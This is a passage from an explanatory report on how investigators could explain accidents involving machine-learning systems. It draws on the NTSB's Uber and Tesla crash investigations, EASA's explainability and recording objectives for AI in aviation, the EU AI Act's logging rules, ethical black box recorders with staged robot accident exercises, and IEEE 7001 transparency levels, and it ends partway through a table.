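The NTSB describes this test in two ways, which makes it hard to tell how much the test proves. According to the NTSB's technical report, Uber simulated "the sensor data from the crash". According to the main report, it simulated the circumstances of the crash, including the environment and the pedestrian's known positions. If Uber used the original sensor readings, the test shows that better software could have recognised Herzberg from the same data. If it rebuilt the scene, the test shows only that the new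 software could recognise a simulated pedestrian.

The test also does not show which change made the difference. The new version kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer delayed emergency braking. It also contained other changes that the NTSB did not list, and at least one of them must have affected the classification. Running the original software with only the history rule changed would have shown whether the car could have avoided Herzberg while still misclassifying her, and so how much the classifier's errors mattered on their own.

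The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it could not show whether the system would have recognised her at night.

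Thatcham Research, a British organisation, addressed this gap by driving a standard 2017 XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course, in conditions that replicated the crash. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The test did not require an explanation of how Volvo's system recognised pedestrians. Aircraft investigators could similarly test a landing aid by flying another copy over the same runway at the same time of day, although they could not reproduce every shadow and wet patch.

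The Board also found that an attentive operator would have had a clear view of Herzberg and two to four seconds to notice her and start braking in time to avoid the crash. The car's operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. She told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet, but its data showed no such activity, and a streaming company's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone.

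### A probable cause outside the software

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It named as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department.

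The perception software is not in that statement, but it appears in one of the report's 19 findings as a functional limitation whose "anticipated safety risk" Uber had not adequately managed. In other findings, the NTSB criticises the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable and the decision to turn off Volvo's system. These findings are based on design choices that investigators could read about and company managers could explain.

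This was a reasonable way to investigate a prototype. Everyone expected the software to make mistakes, and Uber had trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, so the Board could treat the misclassification as a foreseeable failure and ask why so little protected Herzberg from it. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg was more explicit about the machine's role in a concurring statement, writing that automation "played a significant part" and that the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place.

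The same approach would explain less in an accident involving a certified landing aid. If the pilot in the imagined landing reacts as quickly as anyone could and the aircraft still leaves the runway, investigators cannot blame inattention. They also cannot treat the error as expected of a prototype, because a certifier has accepted that such errors are rare enough. They would have to explain more about the network than the NTSB did in Tempe, or say that they could not.

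Investigators could still make a causal finding about the network's output. In Tempe, the log shows that the classes were wrong and kept changing, and the written rules show how those changes kept the software from predicting that Herzberg would cross. Under the ATSB's tests of existence and influence, the repeated misclassification would probably qualify as a contributing factor, even though nobody knows what caused it. Uber's repair followed similar reasoning. The company changed the software to keep an object's history regardless of its class, which made misclassification less dangerous without having to guarantee that the classifier would be right.

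The landing aid has fewer written rules to help investigators in this way, and no intermediate classes or predicted paths for them to read. An investigator could show that the wrong position caused the bank to the left, but the steps that produced that position would all be inside the network. A design with separate, recorded steps would give investigators more evidence to explain the accident.

### Tesla crashes and the manufacturer's data

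The NTSB had less data from Tesla's cars, which were on sale to the public, than from Uber's development vehicle, which kept a detailed log of its own decisions. In May 2016, a Model S using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's case summary, data downloaded from the car indicated that both functions were in use.

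The car stored these data on a removable memory card. According to Electronic Design, they included its speed, steering angle, pedal positions, Autopilot state and distance to the vehicle ahead. No commercial tool could read them, so investigators had to rely on Tesla to convert them with its own software. The data included no locations, and Tesla could not supply the car's route, so the NTSB inferred part of it from the starting point, the few possible roads, and the car's speed and turns.

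Such data are good evidence of who or what was driving. After a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018, the NTSB used the downloaded data and the driver's statements to establish that Autopilot had been engaged. For a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the NTSB took the car's speed of 69 mph from its event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Neither the speed nor the Autopilot status shows how the software interpreted what was in front of the car.

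More of this evidence came from a crash five days after Herzberg's death, when a Tesla sport utility vehicle on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs impact energy, in Mountain View, California. The NTSB reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, which summarises the findings, the car lost track of the lane lines and followed other lines to the left, into the triangular area where the road divides. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it detected a "right high-confidence lane line" there and tracked the markings on both sides of the triangle.

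Investigators could therefore say which lines the car had followed. The record also included the software's confidence in one of them, whereas the published Tempe timeline gives no confidence for any class. But a high confidence in the wrong line, like the label "bicycle" in Tempe, does not explain the mistake. To find out why the software made it, investigators would need to test the software on other pictures of worn or branching lines.

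### Rules on what cars must record

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems after a crash. The data had to reflect "the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions", according to a reply from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2018). In related recommendations, the NTSB asked federal agencies to require cars to record these data. Its report on the Mountain View crash again listed the need for recording requirements among the safety issues, as the legal site JD Supra noted.

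Progress has been slow. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a response to an early proposal for federal rules, included a list of recommendations on automated vehicles that still awaited action. In August 2026, nine years after the Williston report, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still stated that there were no requirements to record any parameters of partial or advanced automated driving systems. The detailed record of the Tempe crash existed because Uber wanted it for development, and the manufacturer involved in the next crash may have kept much less.

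UN Regulation No. 157, which entered into force in 2021 and does not apply in the United States, goes further in one area. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention, and requires a data storage system that logs the times of events such as switching the automation on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. The log shows whether the driver or the automation was in control, which is often the first dispute after a crash.

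A log limited to such events would have recorded that the operator engaged the system 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the Tempe crash and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. It would have had no entry for an emergency manoeuvre, because the car never started one. Investigators would have known that the software was driving and did not brake, but not that it had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and repeatedly changed its classification of her.

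## EASA's guidance: separate explanations for investigators and a duty to record

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists safety investigators among the people who need explanations of a learned function. EASA also wants manufacturers to record the function's inputs and outputs in memory that can survive a crash. This is far more than the event log that UN Regulation No. 157 requires of cars.

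EASA wrote the concept paper to show companies what it would probably expect of them. The paper is not law, and EASA warned that it was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply the material to a particular aircraft through a project document called a Certification Review Item. The paper consists of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under many of them, EASA describes "anticipated means of compliance", its current idea of how an applicant could meet the objective. The objectives on explanation have the prefix EXP.

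### One landing explained twice

EASA wants operational explainability to show pilots and other users, in a form they can understand, how the system reached its results. It proposes five attributes for assessing this: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction (the amount of detail), timeliness and validity. Development and post-operations explainability, the kind meant for investigators, covers the system's design in more depth.

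The landing aid imagined earlier would probably count as Level 2A in EASA's classification, because it helps the pilot land by acting through the autopilot and the pilot can override it. At that level, EASA expects the system to give the pilot explanations, which might include its goal, the context of its training, how it usually reasons, the features of the scene it used, any trade-off it made and the sources of its data. EASA also accepts that a long explanation is useless to a pilot with no time to absorb it. The pilot would therefore have to get most of this information in training or before the approach.

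| Moment in the imagined landing | Explanation for the pilot | Explanation for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the approach | The runway is wet and the sun is low, so the aid is near the edge of its operational design domain | The declared limits of that domain, the number of training pictures that combine wet asphalt with low sun, and the test results for them |
| The estimate jumps at 60 feet | "Centreline uncertain", with a tone | Each camera picture in order, with the estimate, the confidence attached to it and any warning from the aid's own monitors |
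| After the accident | None | The network's estimate for the same picture without the strip of repaired asphalt |

Investigators' need for explanations does not depend on the pilot's. EASA expects to require development and post-operations explainability at every level from 1 to 3, with the depth depending mainly on how much harm a failure could do. At Level 1A, AI adds to what the pilot perceives, and EASA's example is improved visual detection of other traffic. EASA expects no new kind of explanation in the cockpit at that level, because the pilot uses the system much like existing ones. At Level 3B, the system is fully autonomous and has no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during the flight.

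Investigators would probably need the automation's recorded data most at Level 3B. After Air France 447 they had the pilots' stick movements and voices, and after Tempe they could interview the operator. After a fully autonomous flight, they would have only the machine's data and the wreckage.

### What the manufacturer assumes about investigators

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. It therefore has to write down what it assumes about an accident investigator's training, but EASA doesn't tell it to check that assumption with an investigation authority. A manufacturer that expected a machine-learning specialist could provide a file of weights and a programming manual, which would be of little use to a team without such a specialist.

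EXP-02 asks the applicant to say what explanation each group needs, but only as far as "necessary to support the development and learning assurance processes". Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that developers chose suitable data, trained the network properly and tested it well enough. The explanations should serve at least three goals:

- to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs;
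- to detect bias that remains after training;
- to support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours.

These are the concerns of people who build or approve a network. They do not include finding out why a particular output was wrong, although EASA names investigators as part of the intended audience. Investigators' specific needs first appear in EXP-09, on recording.

EXP-03 asks the applicant to document its explanation methods. EASA distinguishes between explaining the machine-learning "item", which for the landing aid is the whole trained network, and explaining a single output, such as the estimate of eight metres right. It expects explanations of the whole network to interest mainly developers and those who work on the system after operations, while explanations of one output could help everybody, including pilots. An investigator would need an explanation of the output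 to help understand the accident, and an explanation of the network to judge whether the same error could happen to other aircraft.

For networks that process images, EASA gives examples of each kind of method. Filter visualisations show which pattern makes a unit respond, such as the edge in the two-input unit described earlier. Developers can also find or generate pictures that produce the highest value in a unit. To explain one output, they can display the values that the units produced for the input picture, or draw a saliency map of the points that mattered most to the output.

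Another method, local approximation, replaces the network with a much simpler formula that behaves like it for pictures close to the one in question. An engineer could hide parts of the landing aid's picture in many combinations, run the network on each version, and fit a sum to the results:

estimate ≈ 0.5 + 7 × (repair visible) + 0.5 × (painted line visible)

Each bracket is 1 if that part of the picture is visible and 0 if the engineer has hidden it. With both parts visible, the invented figures give an error of eight metres. With the repair hidden, they give one metre, which suggests the repair is the main source of the error. The formula describes only pictures close to this one, so it can't predict how the aid would behave on another runway. Researchers dispute how faithfully saliency maps reflect what a network computes. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects better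 ones to emerge.

### Confidence and the limits of the design

Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in the learned part's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. Under three more objectives, it should have monitors that check whether the inputs are within the operational design domain (EXP-05), whether the outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06), and whether the confidence is high enough for operation (EXP-07).

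In EXP-05, EASA wants the system to check the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. A range check on the landing aid might test brightness, rain and sun angle separately and find each acceptable. But suppose a tenth of the training pictures showed wet asphalt, a tenth showed low sun and a tenth showed a dark repair. If these occurred independently, only about one picture in a thousand would have shown all three. The network would then have trained on very few pictures like the accident scene, even though each measurement was in range.

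In the imagined landing, a record of the network's confidence would help investigators decide where to look next. If confidence had collapsed when the estimate jumped, the drop could have served as a warning, and the fault would lie in whatever kept that warning from the pilot or the autopilot. Engineers probably wrote that part as ordinary rules, so investigators could read it as they read the Airbus software. If confidence had stayed high, investigators would have to examine the network and its training data.

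A confidence figure is weak evidence about a single error. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so a calibrated landing aid that reports 95 per cent confidence would still be wrong on five of every 100 such occasions. An investigator who found "95 per cent" next to a wrong estimate could not tell from that figure alone whether the confidence measure was faulty or the error was one of the expected five.

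EASA's wording may also leave the monitors' results out of the crash-protected record. EXP-08 requires the applicant to record them, but it refers to the list of data for monitoring day-to-day safety, not the list for accident investigation. EASA does not require crash protection for day-to-day data, so a manufacturer following the wording exactly could store the monitors' warnings in ordinary memory, which a fire might destroy. This may be a drafting slip, since the investigation provisions also require enough data to identify unexpected behaviour. The simplest remedy would be to name the monitors' results in those provisions too.

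### Recording for three purposes

Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses for this data.

| Purpose | Who uses the data | What they look for | Crash protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The operator, such as an airline | Whether crews use the system safely and whether precautions work | Not required |
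| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Departures from expected behaviour, such as inputs that drift away from the design assumptions | Not required |
| Accident and incident investigation | The official investigation authority | The sequence of events that led to the accident | Required if the system is on board an aircraft |

EASA allows one recording system to serve all these purposes, and often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the learned system. Recording should start before or when the system starts, continue while it operates, and stop when it stops or later. In the imagined landing, a recorder that stopped as soon as the pilot disconnected the aid would miss the pictures from the last seconds before the aircraft left the runway. The flight data recorder would still have the aircraft's path, but the lost pictures might have shown whether the network would have recovered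 by itself.

EASA asks for enough data for the operator and the applicant to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and to follow trends over long periods. This data can also help an investigator, though that was not its purpose. If hundreds of earlier landings showed small jumps at runways with the same repairs, the accident would no longer look like an isolated, unexplained event. The ATSB's investigators had no such series for the Qantas data unit, because units of that type had hardly ever failed in the same way.

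For accidents, the data should be enough to "accurately reconstruct the chronological sequence of inputs to and outputs from" the system. They should also allow investigators to identify any unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident, and any moment when communication or cooperation between the system and the user broke down. EASA notes that identifying these breakdowns may require recordings of conversations, or images of what the user did at the controls. The BEA asked for cockpit images after Air France 447, and a new requirement for them would raise the same privacy concerns.

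EASA's requirements for the recorder itself address several difficulties that investigators had in earlier accidents. The data should be stored in crashworthy memory that preserves it for long periods without power. Manufacturers should also make the memory easier to find and read after an accident, which would have mattered for Air France 447, whose recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. They should also provide tools and documents for converting the data into a readable form, which only Tesla could do for its own data after the Williston crash.

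Crash protection may be a bigger change for small aircraft than for airliners. EASA notes that large aeroplanes and large helicopters must already carry flight recorders. Many light aircraft, a natural market for a system like PilotEye, have none, and EASA's wording does not exempt them. A recorder could noticeably raise the system's price, and owners put off by the price would go without its warnings.

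### The missing internal state

EASA asks for inputs and outputs to be recorded, but its provisions on accident investigation do not mention the network's internal state (the values it computes between input and output) or which version of the network was flying. Whether these omissions matter depends on how the function works.

If a network's weights, w, do not change in flight and it treats every picture separately, its output y depends only on the current picture x:

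y = f(x; w)

Replaying the picture through the same version of the network therefore recovers every intermediate value, so recording those values would add little except a check that the replay matched the original. Recording the network's version is more important, because a supplier may have issued an update since the accident. With a version number in the crash-protected memory, investigators would know which version to request.

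A function with memory is harder to replay. It might use the last several seconds of pictures to steady its estimate, and carry a set of values, h, from each moment to the next:

yₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁; w)

hₜ = g(xₜ, hₜ₋₁; w)

To reproduce the output at the moment of the accident, an investigator needs either the function's stored values from just before it or every input since the function started. EASA's rule that recording begins no later than the function does would provide every input, as long as the recorder never overwrote the early part of the flight or dropped a frame. Saving the stored values at regular intervals would solve this, since investigators could start the replay from the last saved values. The storage needed depends on the design of the function.

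The provisions also leave open where the system begins and ends. EASA uses "AI-based system" for the complete equipment and "AI/ML constituent" for the learned part inside it. It asks for a confidence figure on the constituent's output, but for accident investigation it asks only for the inputs and outputs of the AI-based system. In the landing aid, ordinary software might smooth the network's estimates before sending them to the autopilot. The system's output would then be the smoothed position rather than the raw estimate that jumped.

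In the Tempe crash, the most important records were intermediate results, the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" that Uber's system kept switching between. A recorder that stored only the inputs and outputs of the whole system would have shown a woman crossing the road in the lidar data and a car that did not brake. Investigators could have recovered the labels by replaying the data, but only with Uber's software and enough of its computing equipment. EASA's separate requirement to identify unexpected behaviour may justify recording intermediate results, and a manufacturer could easily record a position or a label. A list of recording points would be clearer than leaving each applicant to interpret the word "system".

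### Explanation as evidence for approval

Certifiers need explanations because they cannot trace a network's weights back to written requirements, as they can with ordinary software. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describes existing standards such as DO-178, the main one for aircraft software, as insufficient for systems developed from data.

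EASA's approach is learning assurance, much of which it developed with Daedalean, the company behind PilotEye. Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which they break requirements down into smaller ones, build the parts, and then test each level against its requirements on the way back up. In their first joint project, which ended in March 2020, EASA and Daedalean added a second V to make a W. In this process, developers collect and label data, train the network, and test it on data kept out of training. They then convert it for the aircraft's computer, test it again, and check independently that they used the data correctly.

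In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) reported on a second joint project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. They call it a fundamental requirement that a network keep its performance guarantees when it moves from the development computers to the aircraft. Engineers often simplify a network at this point so that it runs fast enough, and the simplified version can give slightly different answers. An investigator who replayed the accident pictures on the original network would then be testing a different function from the one that flew.

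The second project used Daedalean's visual traffic detector as its example. EASA and the company chose it because it had a safety benefit, was as complex as future products were likely to be, and could lead to more autonomous aircraft. One aim was to find out which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", explanation methods could fill. They concluded that the methods had a role in both learning assurance and human-machine interaction, and identified techniques for each. EASA's examples of methods in Issue 02 come from this work.

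Explanation adds to testing mainly by revealing when a network reached the right answer for a bad reason. If almost every glider in the detector's training and test pictures appeared against a bright cloud, the network could score well by responding to the clouds. More tests on similar pictures would not expose this. A saliency map that highlighted the cloud instead of the glider would give engineers a reason to collect pictures of gliders against hills.

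The same methods provide much weaker proof that a network has no unintended behaviour. Engineers may find nothing strange in a few hundred outputs, and the network may still fail on the next scene. EASA recognises a version of this problem. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite without which explainability is "impractical", and concedes that the W-shaped process may not make a network's inner design transparent enough. Approval therefore has to depend mainly on test results.

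The second project is useful evidence of how EASA thinks, but it wasn't an independent assessment of the detector. The company that hoped to sell the system wrote the report with the agency that would decide whether to certify it, and they stated that nobody should expect a particular decision based on the report. A separate organisation would have to repeat the explanation methods on the detector to show how well they work.

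The product's approval is still uncertain. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, was the manager who spoke of a certification early in 2026. In CAPA's account, he did not name the traffic detection system he meant, but said continuous safety assessment would support it in service. The list of recent AI work in EASA's September 2026 conference paper includes guidance, proposed rules and research, but no certified system. If approval depends on continuous assessment, data from ordinary flights will be part of the case for keeping the detector in service, and investigators should ask for that data early.

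### From concept paper to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, the first step in a rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications that respond to the high-risk requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI in all sectors of aviation, and says it sets technology-independent requirements instead of changing existing rules. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, puts the rulemaking in a phase that lasts until 2027.

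Article 12 of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also requires that high-risk systems allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs should help to identify risky situations, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article explicitly requires logs to contain inputs only for certain biometric identification systems, and it does not mention accident investigation.

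Article 12 does not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves them to aviation law. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the main EU aviation safety law, so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes airworthiness, air traffic management and drone rules for AI safety components. Article 108 does not carry over the Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months, because that duty is in a different section from those requirements.

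If EASA's aviation rules only met Article 12, they could require something like the event log in UN Regulation No. 157. A landing aid would record when it was engaged, when a monitor raised a warning and when the pilot took over, but investigators would not have the image that led to the wrong estimate. The fuller record in EXP-09 goes well beyond what the Act requires, so it will reach the binding rules only if EASA and the Commission choose to keep it. EASA's public summary of the November 2025 proposal does not mention recorders or investigators.

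The Act's timetable also adds little pressure. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the two kinds of explainability and still lists accident investigators among the audience for the deeper kind.

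According to the same guide, some Level 3 operations could depend on an independent "operational oversight system" that replaces human monitoring. Investigators would then have two systems to explain. If the landing aid had an oversight system, they would need to know what that system received, what it decided and whether it relied on the same camera. Bad data from a shared camera could affect both systems in the same way, much as sideslip could have affected both angle-of-attack sensors on the right side of the Qantas aircraft. EXP-09 would have to apply to the oversight system as fully as to the function it monitors.

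Under the guide's "net safety benefit", an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This may be sensible for a traffic detector that prevents collisions. But EASA expects the depth of development and post-operations explanations to depend mainly on criticality. If the lower level also reduced that depth, investigators could receive less explanation of a system because it had prevented other accidents. EASA could avoid this by keeping the recording requirements unchanged when it lowers the assurance level.

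### The American position and the industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is more general than EASA's paper. It sets out principles for developing assurance methods but has no numbered objectives for applicants. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation requirements, rely on industry standards, and introduce AI step by step, starting where the risks are low. The agency also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

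The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays frozen in service like Daedalean's networks, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A learning system's weights on the day of an accident might be unique to that day, so investigators could not reproduce its behaviour from recorded inputs and outputs without those weights. Two aircraft of the same type could also respond differently to the same runway. Recorders for such systems would have to save the weights whenever they changed.

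Both agencies are waiting for a technical standard that aircraft makers, suppliers and regulators are writing together through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. SAE numbers it ARP6983, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. EASA described the standard as still "under work" in March 2024, and in November 2025 Waller still listed the committee among the groups contributing to the agency's guidance. The standard's methods will matter most in the United States, where the FAA intends to rely on industry standards and has no equivalent of EXP-09.

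Differences between the two systems could affect an investigation on either side of the Atlantic. If an aircraft with an American landing aid crashed in France, the BEA would lead the investigation, and Annex 13 would entitle it to all the evidence. But the designers would have decided years earlier what the aid recorded, under the rules governing its approval. If those rules did not require the aid to store its camera pictures, the BEA could have none to examine.

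## The ethical black box and IEEE 7001: recorders designed for investigators

EASA's recording objective, EXP-09, resembles an older idea from robotics. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal status data. Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol, and Jirotka, a researcher at the University of Oxford, want the law to require such a recorder on all robots and some AI systems, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* They call it an ethical black box because they think it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

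Winfield and Jirotka expected internal data to show investigators why a machine had acted as it did. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies their idea to a robot with an "ethical governor", a component that uses coded rules to decide whether an action is acceptable. According to the paper, an investigator with a record of the governor's states before an accident could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That may be true of a component that follows written rules, but an investigator could have all of a neural network's internal values and still be unable to explain its decision.

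### What the draft standard records

Five years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published version 0.1 of an open standard, which anyone may read and use without a fee. It covers social robots, meaning those that interact directly with people. The recorder keeps one entry about the robot, one about the stored data, and a long series of entries about the robot's operation. When the memory is full, new operating entries overwrite the oldest. These entries can include:

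- sensor inputs, such as touch, distance, acceleration, sound clips and still pictures from the cameras;
- the position commanded for each actuator (a motor that moves part of the robot) and the position it reached;
- the user's commands and the robot's replies;
- the robot's decisions, each as a code number, with a reason if there is one;
- the battery level and the state of the wireless connection.

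The draft gives this example for a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | This is a robot data entry |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | 17 fields, with a placeholder for the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time, to the millisecond |
| batL | 255 | Charge left in the battery |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the wheel on the left |
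| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the wheel on the right |
| irSe | 0.05 from sensors 1 to 5 and 8 | Infrared readings |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | The robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum, for detecting damage to the entry |

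An investigator can check the stated reason against the rest of the entry. Sensors 6 and 7 read higher than the others, which fits an obstacle on one side, and the wheels had moved in opposite directions, which fits a turn.

The draft makes nearly all of this optional. An operating entry must contain the times, its own size and the checksum, but the manufacturer may leave out every sensor, actuator and decision, or log a decision with an empty reason. The checksum is also weak protection for evidence. It can reveal accidental damage, but because it is not cryptographic, anyone who altered an entry could calculate a new one to match. (The draft asks for a 64-bit checksum in a field that holds only 32 bits, a slip that a later version would presumably correct.)

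The suggested sampling rates, every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and every ten seconds for camera pictures, suit a slow indoor robot. In the imagined landing described earlier, the landing aid's estimate jumped a little under six seconds before touchdown. A recorder that saved one picture every ten seconds would have about a four in ten chance of storing none from that period.

The rule most useful to aviation is that data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues also hoped the recorder would let a robot answer a user who asked "Why did you just do that?", but they noted that the robot would have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule. An aircraft maker that wanted to give pilots such explanations would therefore need to draw them from a separate source.

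### The staged accidents

Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues tested the idea in the RoboTIPS project by staging accidents and asking people who did not know the plot to investigate. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the main scenario. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor. The robot has not raised the alarm, and the paramedics see it wandering about, apparently without purpose.

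The team rehearsed this at the Bristol Robotics Lab in April 2022 with a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) reports that five colleagues played the injured person, the neighbour, the paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. Only the man playing the injured person knew the whole plot. Two researchers from Oxford then inspected the robot and the scene, read the recorder's data and interviewed all five. According to RoboTIPS, the team ran the full exercise in July with five volunteers and two new investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. Both pairs of investigators correctly worked out what part the robot had played.

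It is hard to judge how much of that came from the recorder. Winfield credits close study of its data alongside testimony that was "not always reliable", but he kept the pilot's findings secret so that the team could reuse the plot. RoboTIPS promised a full report on the July exercise, but the project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, which runs to February 2025, has no title that matches it.

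The 2020 paper includes an invented investigation of Rose's fall, which at least shows what the researchers expected from each source. In it, the recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's wireless hub, that its navigation sensors were giving bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The recorder has no entry for the fall. Rose explains that she slipped while reaching for a high cupboard. The cleaner mentions wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, and the investigators conclude that this almost certainly damaged the sensors, although nobody tests them.

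The fictional investigators link these facts in a graph by asking, for each pair of events, whether the later one would have happened without the earlier one. This method, why-because analysis, uses the same kind of counterfactual reasoning as the ATSB's test of influence. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm, mainly because too many of its safeguards relied on the same hub.

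### The exoskeleton and the missing data

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of a recorder in use, with a detailed description of the project's third exercise, held in February 2024. In the exercise, a warehouse worker, Paul, wears a powered suit that helps his arms lift boxes. He scuffles with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, against his manager's advice, until a box falls on his face. The suit's recorder stored twelve values a second, half from muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and half from the elbow joints.

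On the day, a fault stopped the recorder from receiving the muscle data. Mike said Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which supported Paul's account, but without the muscle data the investigators could not be confident and never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

The investigators were highly confident about the falling box. Every recorded value went to zero at that moment, which they took to mean that the suit had lost power, and the organisers had in fact disconnected it. The paper calls this "clear and unambiguous evidence". The debriefing revealed, however, that a row of zeros could also mean a faulty recorder, so Winfield and colleagues recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Paul's statement that the suit had stopped responding to his movements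 helps to distinguish a power loss from a recorder fault.

Only people could supply the background to the accident, including the argument, the manager's advice and Paul's decision not to wait for a new supervisor. The investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to interpret, and wanted an exoskeleton specialist on the team and a tool to plot or replay the recording. In hindsight, they thought they should have read the data before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it contains only part of what happened.

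These exercises are weak evidence for how much a recorder adds, because no team investigated the same accident without one. The organisers also knew the answers and had chosen what the recorder would store. Most importantly for aviation, none of the accidents was caused by a learned function. The Pepper followed behaviour that the team had programmed, and the suit had been unplugged. An investigator of the landing aid, by contrast, would find a network that had power, received a good picture and produced a wrong number.

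### IEEE 7001 and its levels

Winfield also chaired the working group for IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It covers software as well as robots, including safety-critical systems.

The standard sets separate transparency scales for users, the general public, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5, and a system can score high for one group and zero for another. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the draft scales. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a button that makes the robot explain its last action. Certifiers need evidence of how the designer checked the system,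 and at higher levels they also need the source code and the composition and origin of the training data.

The investigators' levels are cumulative. The middle column below shortens the draft's wording for robots, and the last column applies it to the landing aid.

| Level | What investigators get | In the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No record |
| 1 | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during the accident | The camera pictures |
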